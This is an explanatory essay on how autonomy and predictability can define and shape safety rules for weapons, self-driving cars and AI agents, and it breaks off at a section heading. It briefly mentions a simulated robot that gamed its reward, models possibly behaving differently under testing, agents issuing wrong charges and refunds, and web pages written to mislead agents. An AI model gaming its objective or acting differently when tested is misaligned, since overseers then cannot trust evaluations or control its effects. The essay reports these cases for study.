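# Predictability and Autonomy as Targets of AI Safety Rules

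## What autonomy and predictability mean, and how a rule can use them

Lawmakers use autonomy and predictability when they write safety rules for machines, including weapons, self-driving cars and AI agents (AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps by using tools or acting on accounts, software or machines). Autonomy is the extent to which a system performs a given function without human intervention. Predictability is how accurately a specified predictor can forecast a system's behavior or effects under specified conditions.

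People tend to confuse autonomy with unpredictability because the machine that worries them most acts alone and does something nobody expected. Drafters of rules have to separate the two properties. A rule for machines that act without a human covers a landmine but not a chatbot whose advice a tired doctor follows without checking. A rule for machines whose behaviour nobody can foresee might cover the chatbot, but the drafter has to say whose foresight counts and how good it must be. The choice between these rules determines which makers and users have to answer to a regulator, and what evidence they have to bring.

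### Autonomous in what?

Lawyers and engineers routinely call AI systems autonomous, but the legal scholar Simon Chesterman observed in *Artificial Intelligence and The Problem of Autonomy* (2019) that they pay surprisingly little attention to what the word means. He starts with the example of cars, calling cruise control automated because it holds a speed while the driver supervises. He calls a car autonomous when it can make decisions without input from the driver.

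A system can be autonomous in some decisions and not in others. If a passenger types in an address and falls asleep, the car is autonomous in steering, braking and picking a route, but not at all in choosing where to go. Autonomy is a relation between a system, a function and a human, so whether a system is autonomous can change when any of the three changes.

Calling a whole car "autonomous" or "supervised" can hide who is responsible for a critical function, as a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 shows. An Uber test car driving itself hit and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. Its software determined 1.3 seconds before impact that the car needed to brake hard, but, as Chesterman recounts from the crash investigators' report, Uber had disabled emergency braking to avoid erratic driving. The safety driver was supposed to brake instead. The system had no way of alerting her,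 and police concluded that she had most likely been watching a video.

Weapons lawyers already assess autonomy one function at a time. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, defines a weapon as autonomous if it selects and attacks targets without human intervention, whether or not it also flies itself. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) cites a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) that found 154 existing weapon systems with autonomy in some aspect of targeting. Of these, 49 met the ICRC's definition. Another 50 used automatic target recognition to advise a human, who then decided whether to attack.

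Chesterman's distinction between "automated" and "autonomous" is harder to maintain than it looks. The ICRC's 2019 report finds no clear technical difference between the two, and notes that engineers keep reclassifying older autonomous systems as merely automated. Defining autonomy by function avoids this problem. Under that definition, a thermostat is autonomous in switching on the boiler, since autonomy doesn't imply cleverness or danger.

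A system is still autonomous while a human supervises it. An operator who can stop the system can end its autonomy, but until the operator does so, the system performs the function alone.

### The five parts of predictability

A claim that a system is predictable is incomplete unless it states who predicts, what they predict, in which conditions, how far ahead and how accurately. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a paper proposing the subject as a research field, gives an example that includes all five. A self-driving car is about to set off for the mountains in rain and fog, and the passengers want to know whether they will arrive safely. The passengers are the predictors, and they are predicting safe arrival, which is much easier to predict than every turn of the wheel. The conditions are this road in this weather, and the forecast must cover the whole trip. Its accuracy is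 how well the stated chance of arriving safely matches what happens, which statisticians can measure with standard scores.

Whether a system counts as predictable can depend on who is predicting, what they know, and which parts of its behaviour they need to foresee. An engineer with a self-driving car's test records may predict its behaviour well when a passenger can only guess. Sometimes people want part of the behaviour to surprise them. A company that asks a language model for a marketing speech hopes for fresh wording, and needs to foresee only that the speech will follow the outline and offend nobody.

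The same paper describes six hypothetical self-driving cars, all of which succeed 62.5% of the time on average across roads that vary in how winding and how foggy they are. Car A's failures depend almost entirely on bends, and car B's on fog. Predicting the failures of cars C and D well requires knowing about both. The failures of cars E and F follow either no simple pattern or none at all. Car A's owner can keep it off winding roads, but car F's owner can't tell which trips to cancel. The example isn't evidence about real cars, but it shows that a rule setting only a minimum average would treat all six alike.

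The ICRC also distinguishes between narrow and broad predictability. Narrow predictability is knowing the process by which a system works, and broad predictability is knowing the outcome of using it in particular circumstances. A person can know a lot about either one and little about the other.

### Four things that predictability is not

A system is deterministic if the same input, from the same starting state, always produces the same output. The generator that supplies random numbers to a computer game is usually deterministic. Anyone who knows its method and starting number can work out every number that follows, but a player who doesn't know the starting number can't predict the next one. So a deterministic system can be predictable to one person and unpredictable to another, and a drafter who demands determinism may get a system that repeats itself exactly but that none of its users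 can predict. Chance does not rule out prediction either. Nobody can predict the next spin of a fair roulette wheel, but a casino that takes a million one-chip bets on red at a single-zero wheel can expect to win about 27,000 chips, give or take a couple of thousand.

Reliability is how often a system does what it is meant to do. Engineers have traditionally judged machinery and weapons by it, as the ethicist Wendell Wallach noted in *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2016). An unreliable system can still be predictable. For example, a car that fails on every winding road and nowhere else is unreliable in the mountains, but it is very predictable. An article in Ethik und Militär, a journal on military ethics, argues that the useful question is whether a system is reliable for a given task in the hands of a given user.

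Explainability concerns why a system did what it did. If a delivery robot fails to bring a parcel, an investigator may be able to reconstruct the cause from its logs. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* emphasizes whether anyone could have anticipated the failure before the robot left. Anticipating a failure is different from explaining it, and more useful to the person waiting for the parcel.

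Legal foreseeability depends on what somebody should have predicted, not on what they did predict. If a robot's maker never tests it on ice and it slides into a cyclist, a court could still call the accident foreseeable, because one winter trial would have exposed the fault. The paper's test for liability is whether "any available and conceivable diligent method" would have predicted the harm. This is stricter than the usual test in negligence law, which is whether a reasonable person would have foreseen it. Under either test, a maker can be liable for a harm it did not predict.

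### Learned systems

Most existing autonomous weapons run on rules that programmers wrote by hand. An air defence system, for example, may fire at any object within a certain range of speeds and on a certain path, and an engineer can read the source code to see which radar readings will make it fire. A learned system's behaviour comes mainly from training on data. To build an image recogniser, developers supply labelled pictures, and a training procedure adjusts a very large set of numbers until the outputs match the labels. The resulting program is mostly multiplication and addition. The same code with different numbers could sort cats from dogs or tanks from tractors, so reading it shows how the numbers combine but almost nothing about which label a picture will get. Engineers can also inspect the numbers, but they seldom find one that represents a rule a person could check, and methods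 for extracting an explanation from the numbers remain partial.

Training can also produce a system that meets the developer's stated goal in a way the developer did not anticipate. The ICRC recounts the case of a simulated six-legged robot that was rewarded for walking with its feet touching the ground as little as possible. It learned to flip onto its back and walk on its elbows, so its feet never touched the ground. Some systems also keep learning after release, so earlier test results apply to a version that no longer exists.

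The ICRC concludes that learned systems are much more unpredictable than rule-based ones. This is true of their process, but it doesn't necessarily hold for their outcomes. Car A could be an entirely learned system, and its owner would still know which roads to avoid. People have to find out by experiment whether real learned systems resemble car A or car F, because they can't tell from the code.

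### Four systems on both scales

An anti-vehicle mine, an automatic gun that defends a warship, a chatbot advising a doctor and an agent with open access to the web cover a useful range of autonomy and predictability. Their placements below are judgements about ordinary use.

| System | Function in question | Autonomy in that function | Predictability of the process | Predictability of the effects |
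|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-vehicle mine | Setting off the explosion | Complete once laid | High | Low |
| Naval defence gun, automatic mode | Selecting and firing at incoming objects | High, with a supervisor who can stop it | High | Fairly high at sea and for short periods |
| Chatbot advising a doctor | Deciding the treatment | None | Low | Middling, and dependent on the doctor |
| Agent with open web access | Completing an errand online | High | Low | Low |

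The mine is a very simple weapon that goes off when there is enough weight on its fuse. *Mines other than Anti-Personnel Mines* (2012), a brief by the Geneva International Centre for Humanitarian Demining (GICHD), reports work at Loughborough University showing that a running man can press on the ground with a force equivalent to 213 kg. People had long assumed that it took more than 150 kg to set off the mine, which would spare anyone on foot. An eight-year-old boy who weighs 30 kg can reach 146 kg running downhill.

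The larger surprises come from a mine's surroundings. In north-west Cambodia, farmers grew richer and bought tractors, which set off deeply buried mines in fields that people had walked across safely for years, even though the fuses had not changed. In Mozambique, according to an ICRC account that GICHD quotes, a single anti-vehicle mine cut two villages off from the rest of their province for more than ten years, which no one could have predicted from understanding the fuse.

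Predictability also depends on scale. *The Humanitarian and Developmental Impact of Anti-Vehicle Mines* (GICHD and SIPRI, 2019) reports 569 casualties from known or suspected anti-vehicle mine incidents in 2018, 53% of them civilians. An analyst looking at a whole war could have predicted that many of the victims would be civilians, but the soldier who lays one mine can't predict who will drive over it, or in which decade.

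The naval gun works in much the same way, by checking sensor readings against a fixed threshold. Its effects are easier to foresee because crews switch on the automatic mode for limited periods, in places with few civilians, against objects that behave like missiles. These conditions are not properties of the gun, and the effects of the same software would be far harder to foresee near a busy airport. The ICRC notes that even in military use, air defence systems have shot down friendly aircraft before an operator could deactivate the system.

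The chatbot is the opposite case. It doesn't treat patients, so it has no autonomy in the function that matters to the patient. But the doctor cannot foresee its wording and may struggle to foresee which cases it will get wrong. What reaches the patient depends on how much the doctor checks its output.

Nobody can read the agent's internal process or control its surroundings. Each page it opens is new input written by strangers, some of whom may be trying to mislead it. Researchers have put small stickers on a stop sign and made image recognisers of the kind used in self-driving cars mistake it for a speed limit sign. Anyone who publishes on the open web can try something similar on an agent that reads their page.

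### Trigger and requirement

A rule has a trigger, the property that makes it apply to a system, and a requirement, the conditions the system must then meet. If every lorry over a certain weight must carry a device that logs driving hours, weight is the trigger and carrying the device is the requirement. Meeting the requirement does not change the lorry's weight. The two are easier to confuse in arguments about AI, where a drafter who says a rule is "about autonomy" may mean that autonomy is the trigger or that the requirement concerns autonomy.

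A single rule can use autonomy to determine which systems it covers and predictability to determine what it requires of them. The treaty that the ICRC wants states to adopt works this way. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the ICRC counts a weapon as autonomous if it selects and engages targets without further human intervention after someone activates it. Definitions in the UN talks are similar. This definition includes mines and close-in naval guns, but excludes weapons that only navigate by themselves and software that only advises, such as a chatbot advising a targeting officer. It applies whether or not the weapon is a learned system. Existing treaties don't distinguish learned systems from others either, a gap that *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) criticises.

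For weapons inside the definition, the ICRC would ban any whose functioning and effects a human user cannot understand, predict and explain. The ICRC's 2026 paper includes all five parts of predictability. It requires the commander or other user to foresee, "with a reasonable degree of certainty", the effect of every possible strike, throughout the area where the weapon is active, from activation until it stops working. The proposed limits on area, duration and number of engagements reduce what the commander has to predict. It would be very hard for an anti-vehicle mine with no self-destruct timer, on a road that civilians will use after the war, to meet this standard.

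The wording combines requirements that a weapon could meet separately. If somebody had charted a weapon's failures as thoroughly as car A's, it might satisfy "predict" but fail "explain". The ICRC treats weapons that incorporate machine learning as likely to be unpredictable, without distinguishing prediction from explanation.

The proposal also addresses autonomy by requiring that a human be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off wherever feasible. The ICRC would ban autonomous weapons that target people, partly because it finds them ethically unacceptable, and better prediction would not answer that objection. Chesterman separates the concerns in a similar way. With driverless cars the concern is managing risk, with weapons it is whether a machine should make such decisions at all, and with public authorities that decide by algorithm it is legitimacy. Predictability helps most with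 risk, but a regulator managing risk soon needs a number, which "a reasonable degree of certainty" does not provide.

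## How predictability is measured

To measure predictability, a regulator must first decide what to measure. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* gives a formal account. A system takes a task from a user and produces an output, and somebody judges how good the result is. The paper calls this judgement "validity", and it can be anything a person can measure, such as whether a car arrived safely, whether an answer broke a content policy, or how much energy the job used. A predictor takes information about the system, the user and the task, and returns a probability for each possible result.

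A predictor for a translation program needs no French, only a record showing that the program does badly on legal documents.

The paper then defines a system's unpredictability, Q, as the lowest average penalty that any allowed predictor can reach:

Q = min E[ S(p̂, v) ], over all predictors p̂ in the family F_b

Here p̂ is the forecast and v is the actual result. S is a scoring rule that gives worse forecasts a bigger penalty, and E is the average over the situations the system meets. F_b is the set of predictors that somebody can build within a budget b, which may limit data, computing power or time.

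How predictable a system appears depends on the inspector's budget. Of the paper's six imaginary cars, car C fails in a pattern that depends on both bends and fog. It is hard to predict for an inspector who may use only one of these facts, but fairly easy for one who may use both. Both assessments are correct, so a rule that sets a maximum Q also has to fix the inspector's budget. With an unlimited budget, which no inspector has, any fully deterministic system would have a Q of zero.

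### Scoring five forecasts

A common choice for S is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the result, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. In an invented example, a forecaster estimates the chance that a self-driving car will finish each of five trips without help.

| Trip | Forecast | Finished? | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | Yes | 0.01 |
| 2 | 90% | Yes | 0.01 |
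| 3 | 90% | Yes | 0.01 |
| 4 | 40% | Yes | 0.36 |
| 5 | 40% | No | 0.16 |

The squared gaps add up to 0.55, so the Brier score is 0.11. A perfect score is 0. Someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25, and someone who is always certain and always wrong scores 1.

Calibration is how closely stated chances match how often the event happens. One forecaster gave a car a 90% chance of finishing each of three trips, and it finished all three, a gap of 10 percentage points. She gave it a 40% chance on each of two other trips, and it finished one, also a gap of 10 points.

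Now take a lazier forecaster who knows only that the car usually finishes four trips in five, and says 80% every time. The car did finish four of the five, so his calibration is perfect. But his Brier score is 0.16, which is worse than hers, because he gave the failed trip the same 80% as the rest. An owner who cancels any trip with a forecast below 50% would have avoided the breakdown by listening to the first forecaster, at the cost of one trip that would have gone fine. The second forecaster would never have told the owner to cancel anything. A rule that demanded only good calibration would prefer him. (Five trips are far too few to judge anyone's calibration in practice.)

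A Brier score also means little without a baseline. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The best possible forecast, a 70% chance of heads on every toss, still scores 0.21 because each toss is random. A forecaster who always gives a 99% chance of success to a machine that works 99% of the time scores about 0.01 while knowing nothing about when it fails.

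In one of the paper's real examples, a competition where AI agents solved navigation tasks, a forecast based on the overall success rate scored 0.248, and one based on each agent's own success rate scored 0.176. Adding three facts about each task (the reward's size, distance and position) improved the score to 0.154. Using every recorded feature of the task improved it only to 0.148.

### Predictable failure

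A system that always fails is perfectly predictable, so a regulator can't just minimise Q. The paper proposes weighing Q against how well the system performs. In the navigation competition, the entry Sparklemotion succeeded more often than the entry Juohmaru but was much harder to predict, and the paper suggests that a buyer could reasonably prefer Juohmaru.

Another option is to keep the better system and refuse some of the work. The paper calls the remaining conditions the "validity envelope", the largest set in which the system's expected performance stays above a stated minimum and the predictor's penalty stays below a stated maximum. In one experiment, researchers used versions of GPT-3, an early large language model, to reformat messy data. They trained a small separate model to forecast, before each run, how likely GPT-3 was to get the task right. By refusing every task with a forecast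 chance of success below 1%, they avoided 46% of the failures and lost 1.5% of the right answers. The share of right answers rose from 55% across all tasks to 69% among the tasks they kept.

GPT-3's own confidence was a slightly better predictor than the separate model. For the largest version of GPT-3, its Brier score was 0.096, against 0.125 for the separate model (lower is better). But researchers could read that confidence only after running GPT-3, which costs money. If an agent makes payments, a forecast made after the run may also come too late to stop them.

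### The same mistake or a different one

Two programs can each fail 20% of the time on the same ten tasks, one by always failing the same two tasks and the other by failing each task at random one time in five. As with cars A and F, their average scores are identical.

Statisticians separate these cases by splitting error into bias, the part that is the same each time, and variance, the part that changes from run to run:

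error = bias² + variance

If a program passes a task with probability p, bias² is (1 − p)² and variance is p(1 − p). They add up to the failure rate, 1 − p. The first program's error is all bias. For the second program, p is 0.8, so bias² is 0.04 and variance is 0.16, or 80% of the error.

Variance also limits how low the Brier score can go. Anyone who has watched the first program for long enough can forecast all its results perfectly. The best forecast for the second, even after years of watching, is 80% each time, which scores 0.16 on average, the same as the variance.

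In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured the share of language models' error that comes from variance, which they call "error-incoherence". They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all released in 2025. The tasks included multiple-choice science and general knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and questions about how a model would behave in safety-relevant situations. They usually ran each question at least 30 times.

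The share from variance rose with the length of the model's reasoning, and on the software repairs with the number of actions it took. Hard questions might both take longer and produce more scattered errors, so the researchers also compared runs of the same question, splitting them at the median length. The longer runs had a much higher share from variance, though the two groups were about equally accurate. This is the best evidence in the paper, because the difficulty of the question can't explain the difference. Giving models a larger reasoning budget, however, slightly reduced the share for every model except Sonnet 4.

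Model size had mixed effects. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions, but on the hardest questions the share of error due to variance stayed level or rose, though that trend was noisy. Averaging several answers helped more dependably. When the researchers averaged o4-mini's answers, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, while bias did not change. This works for exam questions but not for most actions, because an agent can't send 32 versions of an email and average them.

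Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI systems' failures on hard tasks are likely to resemble industrial accidents and less likely to come from consistently pursuing a wrong goal. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence about length. On a single pass-or-fail task, the share of error from variance equals the pass rate, so a model that goes from never solving a task to solving it half the time becomes more "incoherent" while getting better. The tasks also had clear right answers, and the researchers expect that bias could come to dominate where developers reward the wrong thing in training.

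There is also evidence of consistent failure. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, a paper on the very large samples needed to measure rare failures, Kim, Gu and colleagues tested three models on school maths problems whose details could be varied, and found that the failures were systematic rather than random. This may be compatible with what Hägele and colleagues found on longer tasks, because school maths takes little reasoning.

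### Agents that improve faster than they settle down

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents built on 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents attempted two sets of tasks. The 165 tasks in GAIA required browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps. The tasks in τ-bench simulated an airline's customer service desk, and the researchers used only 26 of the 50 because earlier work had found errors in the other 24.

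They call the success rate "accuracy" and use "reliability" for a group of other properties, which they measure in twelve ways under four headings.

| Property | What the researchers did | What they found in newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Ran each task five times and compared results, actions and costs | Little improvement, and smaller models often did as well or better |
| Robustness | Reworded instructions, broke tools and changed data formats | Most models coped with broken tools and new formats; rewording still caused failures |
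| Predictability | Asked the agent, after each task, how confident it was | Better calibration; mixed results in telling successes from failures |
| Safety | Used a language model to find broken rules and rate the harm | Fewer violations, with wrong charges and refunds the most common |

The headline score averages the first three properties. The researchers left safety out because an average could hide a rare disaster. Over 24 months of model releases, this score rose much more slowly than accuracy. It improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely on GAIA.

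Part of that slow rise comes from how the researchers built the score. For each task, the consistency of results is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that fails all five runs gets a perfect 1, while an agent that succeeds in four of the five gets 0.36, even though a customer would rather have the second agent. An agent's consistency score therefore falls when it improves from failing every run to succeeding in most of them. Two of the three robustness measures also had little room to rise because they were already near their maximum for most models.

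Besides calibration, Rabanser and colleagues measured discrimination, the chance that an agent reports higher confidence on a task it got right than on one it got wrong. Discrimination generally improved on the airline tasks, but on GAIA it did not noticeably improve, and in some of the most recent models it got worse. On tasks like GAIA's, an owner who checks only the low-confidence results is not catching a clearly larger share of the errors than with earlier models.

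These measurements cover only a narrow kind of predictability: how well the agent can forecast its own success after it has finished a task. A separate predictor with the agent's test records might be more accurate, or might be able to forecast success before the agent starts, but the study did not test one. The study also used a single software setup for each set of tasks, and other setups could give different results.

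### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

An average success rate can overstate how well a system works for someone who has to rely on it every time. Zhou, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *Accuracy, Stability, and Repeated-Run Reliability of Large Language Models* that the average pass rate on programming tasks overstated what a model could do without retries by up to 17.8 percentage points. The gap was widest for models in the middle of the range, which makes sense because the results of a model that passes everything or nothing can't vary between runs.

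The same gap appears in the best models on questions that most people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents 544 questions in groups of four. Each group has an original question and three variations, which change the wording, the objects or the layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). One question shows some coffee mugs and asks how many have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

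The five best of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. All five scored 100% when one success in four tries was enough, so they were able to answer these questions. But they averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and all the variations in a group. The best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%.

A model scores lower when it must get several answers in a row right than when each answer is counted separately. A model that is right 97% of the time, with errors scattered at random, will get four in a row right only about 89% of the time. Somebody who wants to leave a system running unattended needs the stricter count, because nobody will be there to try again.

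The scores don't estimate how often these models fail on everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong at least once in four tries. The exam does show where the models are weak. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than on text. A user could therefore keep the models away from work that depends on counting things in pictures.

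### Why one prompt can get two answers

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every possible next token. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero, the model always takes the token with the highest score, so the same prompt should produce the same answer. In practice the answers often differ. Rabanser and colleagues saw results vary between runs even though they set the temperature to zero wherever a model allowed it.

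Rounding can change what a language model writes. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰, the 0.1 is lost in rounding, so subtracting 10²⁰ leaves 0. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, the answer is 0.1. The order in which a computer adds a long list of numbers can therefore change the total slightly. When two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny change can alter which one the model picks, and the rest of the text then follows from a different token.

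Engineers usually attributed this variation to the chips, which do many calculations in parallel and may finish them in any order. Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines argued in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) that this is not the main reason. A server handles requests from many people in batches. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, and it affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. A user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment. The same thing happens on other kinds of processor, according to a passage from the work that Willison (2025) quotes.

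Horace He and colleagues rewrote the relevant calculations to give the same results for any batch size, and ran the model Qwen3-8B deterministically. According to an account of the work by Morph (2026), a company that sells code-editing models, 1,000 identical runs produced 80 different outputs before the change and matching outputs afterwards. Morph reports that the change added about 34% overhead.

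This removed the effect of other people's traffic on the model's output at zero temperature. Output can still vary because of deliberate randomness at higher temperatures, or because the provider replaces the model with a new version. But investigators can replay a failure exactly instead of hoping that it happens again.

### New prompts

Repeatable output doesn't make it possible to predict how a model will respond to a new prompt. Suppose a model gets 80% of a certain kind of question right, with answers that vary from run to run, and engineers then make it deterministic, so that each question has one fixed answer. If nothing else changes, about 80% of those answers will be right. The variance between repeats is gone, and all the remaining error counts as bias, but a user with a new question still faces a 20% chance of a wrong answer. The change helps only people who repeat a question and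 know how the model answered it last time.

Nobody can test every prompt in advance. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ different twenty-word prompts, and although nearly all are nonsense, the sensible ones still far outnumber any possible set of tests.

To forecast how a model will respond to new prompts, people have to assume that similar prompts get similar results and that the model doesn't behave differently when people are testing it. The first assumption often fails for prompts that differ only slightly. The agents that Rabanser and colleagues tested sometimes failed a task after a harmless rewording, and even the best models on Humanity's First Exam missed some variations of questions they could answer. To show that a system is predictable, a developer needs a predictor as well as test results, and has to score the predictor's forecasts on prompts it didn't use to build the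 predictor.

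## Weapons law

International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, required military commanders to forecast the effects of their weapons long before diplomats began to discuss autonomous ones. It makes some attacks unlawful because of what the attacker should have expected them to do. States wrote the main rules into Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions in 1977. The United States and Türkiye are not parties to the protocol, but many of its rules also bind non-parties as customary law.

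### Forecasts that the law already requires

A weapon is unlawful in every war if nobody can aim it at a particular military target. Lawyers often cite the V-2 rocket, which Germany fired at London in 1944 and 1945 and could not aim at anything much smaller than a city. A weapon is also unlawful if nobody can limit its effects as the law requires, and a contagious disease is the standard example. Soldiers can also make an indiscriminate attack with an ordinary weapon, for example by shelling a town without choosing a target.

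Under the rule of proportionality, an attack is unlawful if the attacker should expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Judges look at what a reasonable commander would have expected from the information available at the time. A reckless strike may therefore be unlawful even if it happens to hurt nobody, while civilian deaths caused by a freak malfunction may not make a strike unlawful.

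Commanders must also take precautions. They must do everything feasible to check that the target is military, choose weapons and tactics that reduce civilian harm, and call off the attack if it becomes clear that the target is civilian or the harm would be excessive. *Regional Perspectives on the Application of IHL to LAWS* (2025), from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), groups such duties by whether they apply before, during or after an attack. With an autonomous weapon, much of the work has to be done before the attack. A pilot who sees a school bus pull up beside the target can turn away, but somebody who launched an autonomous weapon an hour ago may not know the bus is there. The commander has to predict the circumstances of the attack when activating the weapon, and the prediction has to stay accurate until the weapon stops.

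These rules don't require anyone to predict each shot. A howitzer crew can't say where the next shell will land, but it can learn from tests how the shells scatter. If half of them land within 100 metres of the aiming point, and the scatter follows the same bell curve in every direction, about one in 500 will land more than 300 metres away. The crew can use that figure to judge the risk to a nearby school.

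A learned targeting system could satisfy the same rules in the same way. Suppose it mistakes one tractor in 500 for a tank, at random. A commander couldn't predict which tractors it would mistake, but could still estimate the harm if the error rate measured in tests held where the weapon was used. The estimate would be wrong if the rate was one in 500 in the desert where engineers tested the weapon but one in ten in the farming district where the commander used it.

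A weapon could recognise targets perfectly and still be partly unpredictable. Arthur Holland Michel's *The Black Box, Unlocked* (UNIDIR, 2020) distinguishes technical predictability, which is whether a system performs as well as it did in tests, from operational predictability, which is whether people can anticipate what it will do and encounter once deployed. The operator of a drone that never mistakes a tractor for a tank may still not know where its search will take it, which tank it will hit, or what will be parked beside that tank.

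### Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The state must therefore predict some of the weapon's effects before using it in battle. Reviewers usually consider the weapon's normal, expected use, since almost anything can be misused. They check whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether soldiers can aim it and limit its effects. They can approve it with conditions, such as a ban on using it in towns.

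Each state reviews its own weapons. The protocol creates no inspector and doesn't require states to publish their findings, so outsiders seldom learn what evidence of predictability satisfied a reviewer. During the UN talks in September 2026, Ukraine's delegate pointed out that some parties to the protocol have no review procedures, while some states outside it have effective ones, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine-made transcript.

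Weapons that use machine learning are harder to review because their code reveals little about how they will behave. Reviewers therefore depend on test results, which describe only the version tested. If the maker retrains the system on new images, the weapon may select different targets even though its hardware looks the same. Article 36 covers "new" weapons but doesn't define when a modified weapon becomes new.

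### The December 2025 draft

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that decide by consensus. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) met for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 to agree on elements of a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), without deciding whether the instrument would be a binding treaty. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept a running draft.

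The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), in its version of 18 December 2025, used autonomy to determine which weapons it covered. It described a LAWS as a functionally integrated set of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still met the definition if a human had set the parameters of the target, for example by telling it to look for tanks. The definition did not mention machine learning.

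The draft's most important requirement for predictability was a ban on using LAWS whose effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" to the degree IHL requires in the situation. The draft separately banned inherently indiscriminate LAWS, which would be unlawful anywhere. The first ban depended on the situation, so the same weapon could be lawful in the open ocean and unlawful in a port.

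The draft required effects to be both "anticipated" and "limited", which are different conditions. An army that released a plague could anticipate the deaths but would have no means of limiting them. If it tested an erratic robot inside a walled, empty compound, it could limit the robot's effects without being able to predict what it would do.

The draft listed measures states should take to meet this standard. The people responsible for using a weapon should be able to anticipate and control its effects "adequately", including by restricting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. The draft therefore specified four of the five parts of a predictability claim, namely who predicts (the people responsible for use), what they predict (the weapon's effects), the conditions and the period. It described the fifth part, accuracy, only with the word "adequately".

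The restrictions on area and duration can greatly reduce the number of mistaken strikes a weapon is likely to make. If the imaginary weapon above passes 50 tractors on a road, it has about a 10% chance of hitting at least one. If it stays over a farming district until it has passed 5,000 tractors, it can be expected to hit about ten. Its error rate is the same in both cases, but in the second the commander has to justify far more expected civilian harm under the proportionality rule.

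The draft also addressed systems that learn in the field. Under it, states should ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning." They should also review any modification that significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. Most of these measures used the word "should", while the bans were unconditional.

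### Predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable

The chair circulated a new draft on 7 July 2026. According to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the draft kept the ban on effects that nobody can anticipate and limit, and added requirements that the operation and functioning of LAWS be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The ICRC argued that the ban and the new clause together implement the existing prohibition on indiscriminate weapons and attacks.

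The addition moved attention from the weapon's effects to the weapon itself. An anti-vehicle mine might satisfy the new clause because its fuse is predictable, but still violate the older ban because nobody can predict whom it will harm. A learned weapon that fires only at warships in an otherwise empty sea might comply with the ban and fail the new clause. Its crew could foresee its effects, but nobody could explain how it works.

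States debated the wording in early September. Mexico welcomed the new terms because they would support human control and accountability. It also wanted testers to reproduce the unpredictable conditions of real combat. Peru wanted to keep predictability and reliability and add a mention of the traceability and explainability of effects. Ukraine, which has used many drones in its war with Russia, called the demand for predictability and reliability common sense, because any responsible user or commander would want both.

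Ukraine's argument is a reason for a commander to want a predictable weapon, but it does not establish how predictable the weapon has to be. Singapore said that the United Arab Emirates and others kept raising that question. Singapore and Australia wanted to put "adequately" or "sufficiently" back in front of terms such as "predictable". Australia explained that the qualifier would mean a system should be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement and to ensure that its functioning and effects comply with IHL.

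This answer ties the clause to a purpose. A commander choosing which of two empty hillsides to strike can rely on a much rougher forecast than one deciding whether to strike beside a hospital. Without the qualifier, the clause could be read as demanding certainty that no weapon offers, or as accepting a system merely because it is deterministic. But the answer also makes the clause add less to existing law, which already requires a forecast good enough to judge proportionality.

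The United Kingdom objected that "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" have no distinct legal meaning, though engineers and governments use them widely. It also proposed the qualifier "sufficiently". Its delegate noted that traceability usually means being able to reconstruct a system's data, history and decision logic, not being able to trace a weapon to an accountable commander. The UK preferred to refer simply to explainability.

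The lack of a settled legal meaning for "predictable" is a weaker objection than it may look. Lawyers have applied the term "excessive" to civilian harm for decades without a numerical definition, but they now have the arguments and cases from those decades to work from. States adding "predictable" would have to build a comparable practice for weapons whose test results they prefer to keep secret.

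### The September text

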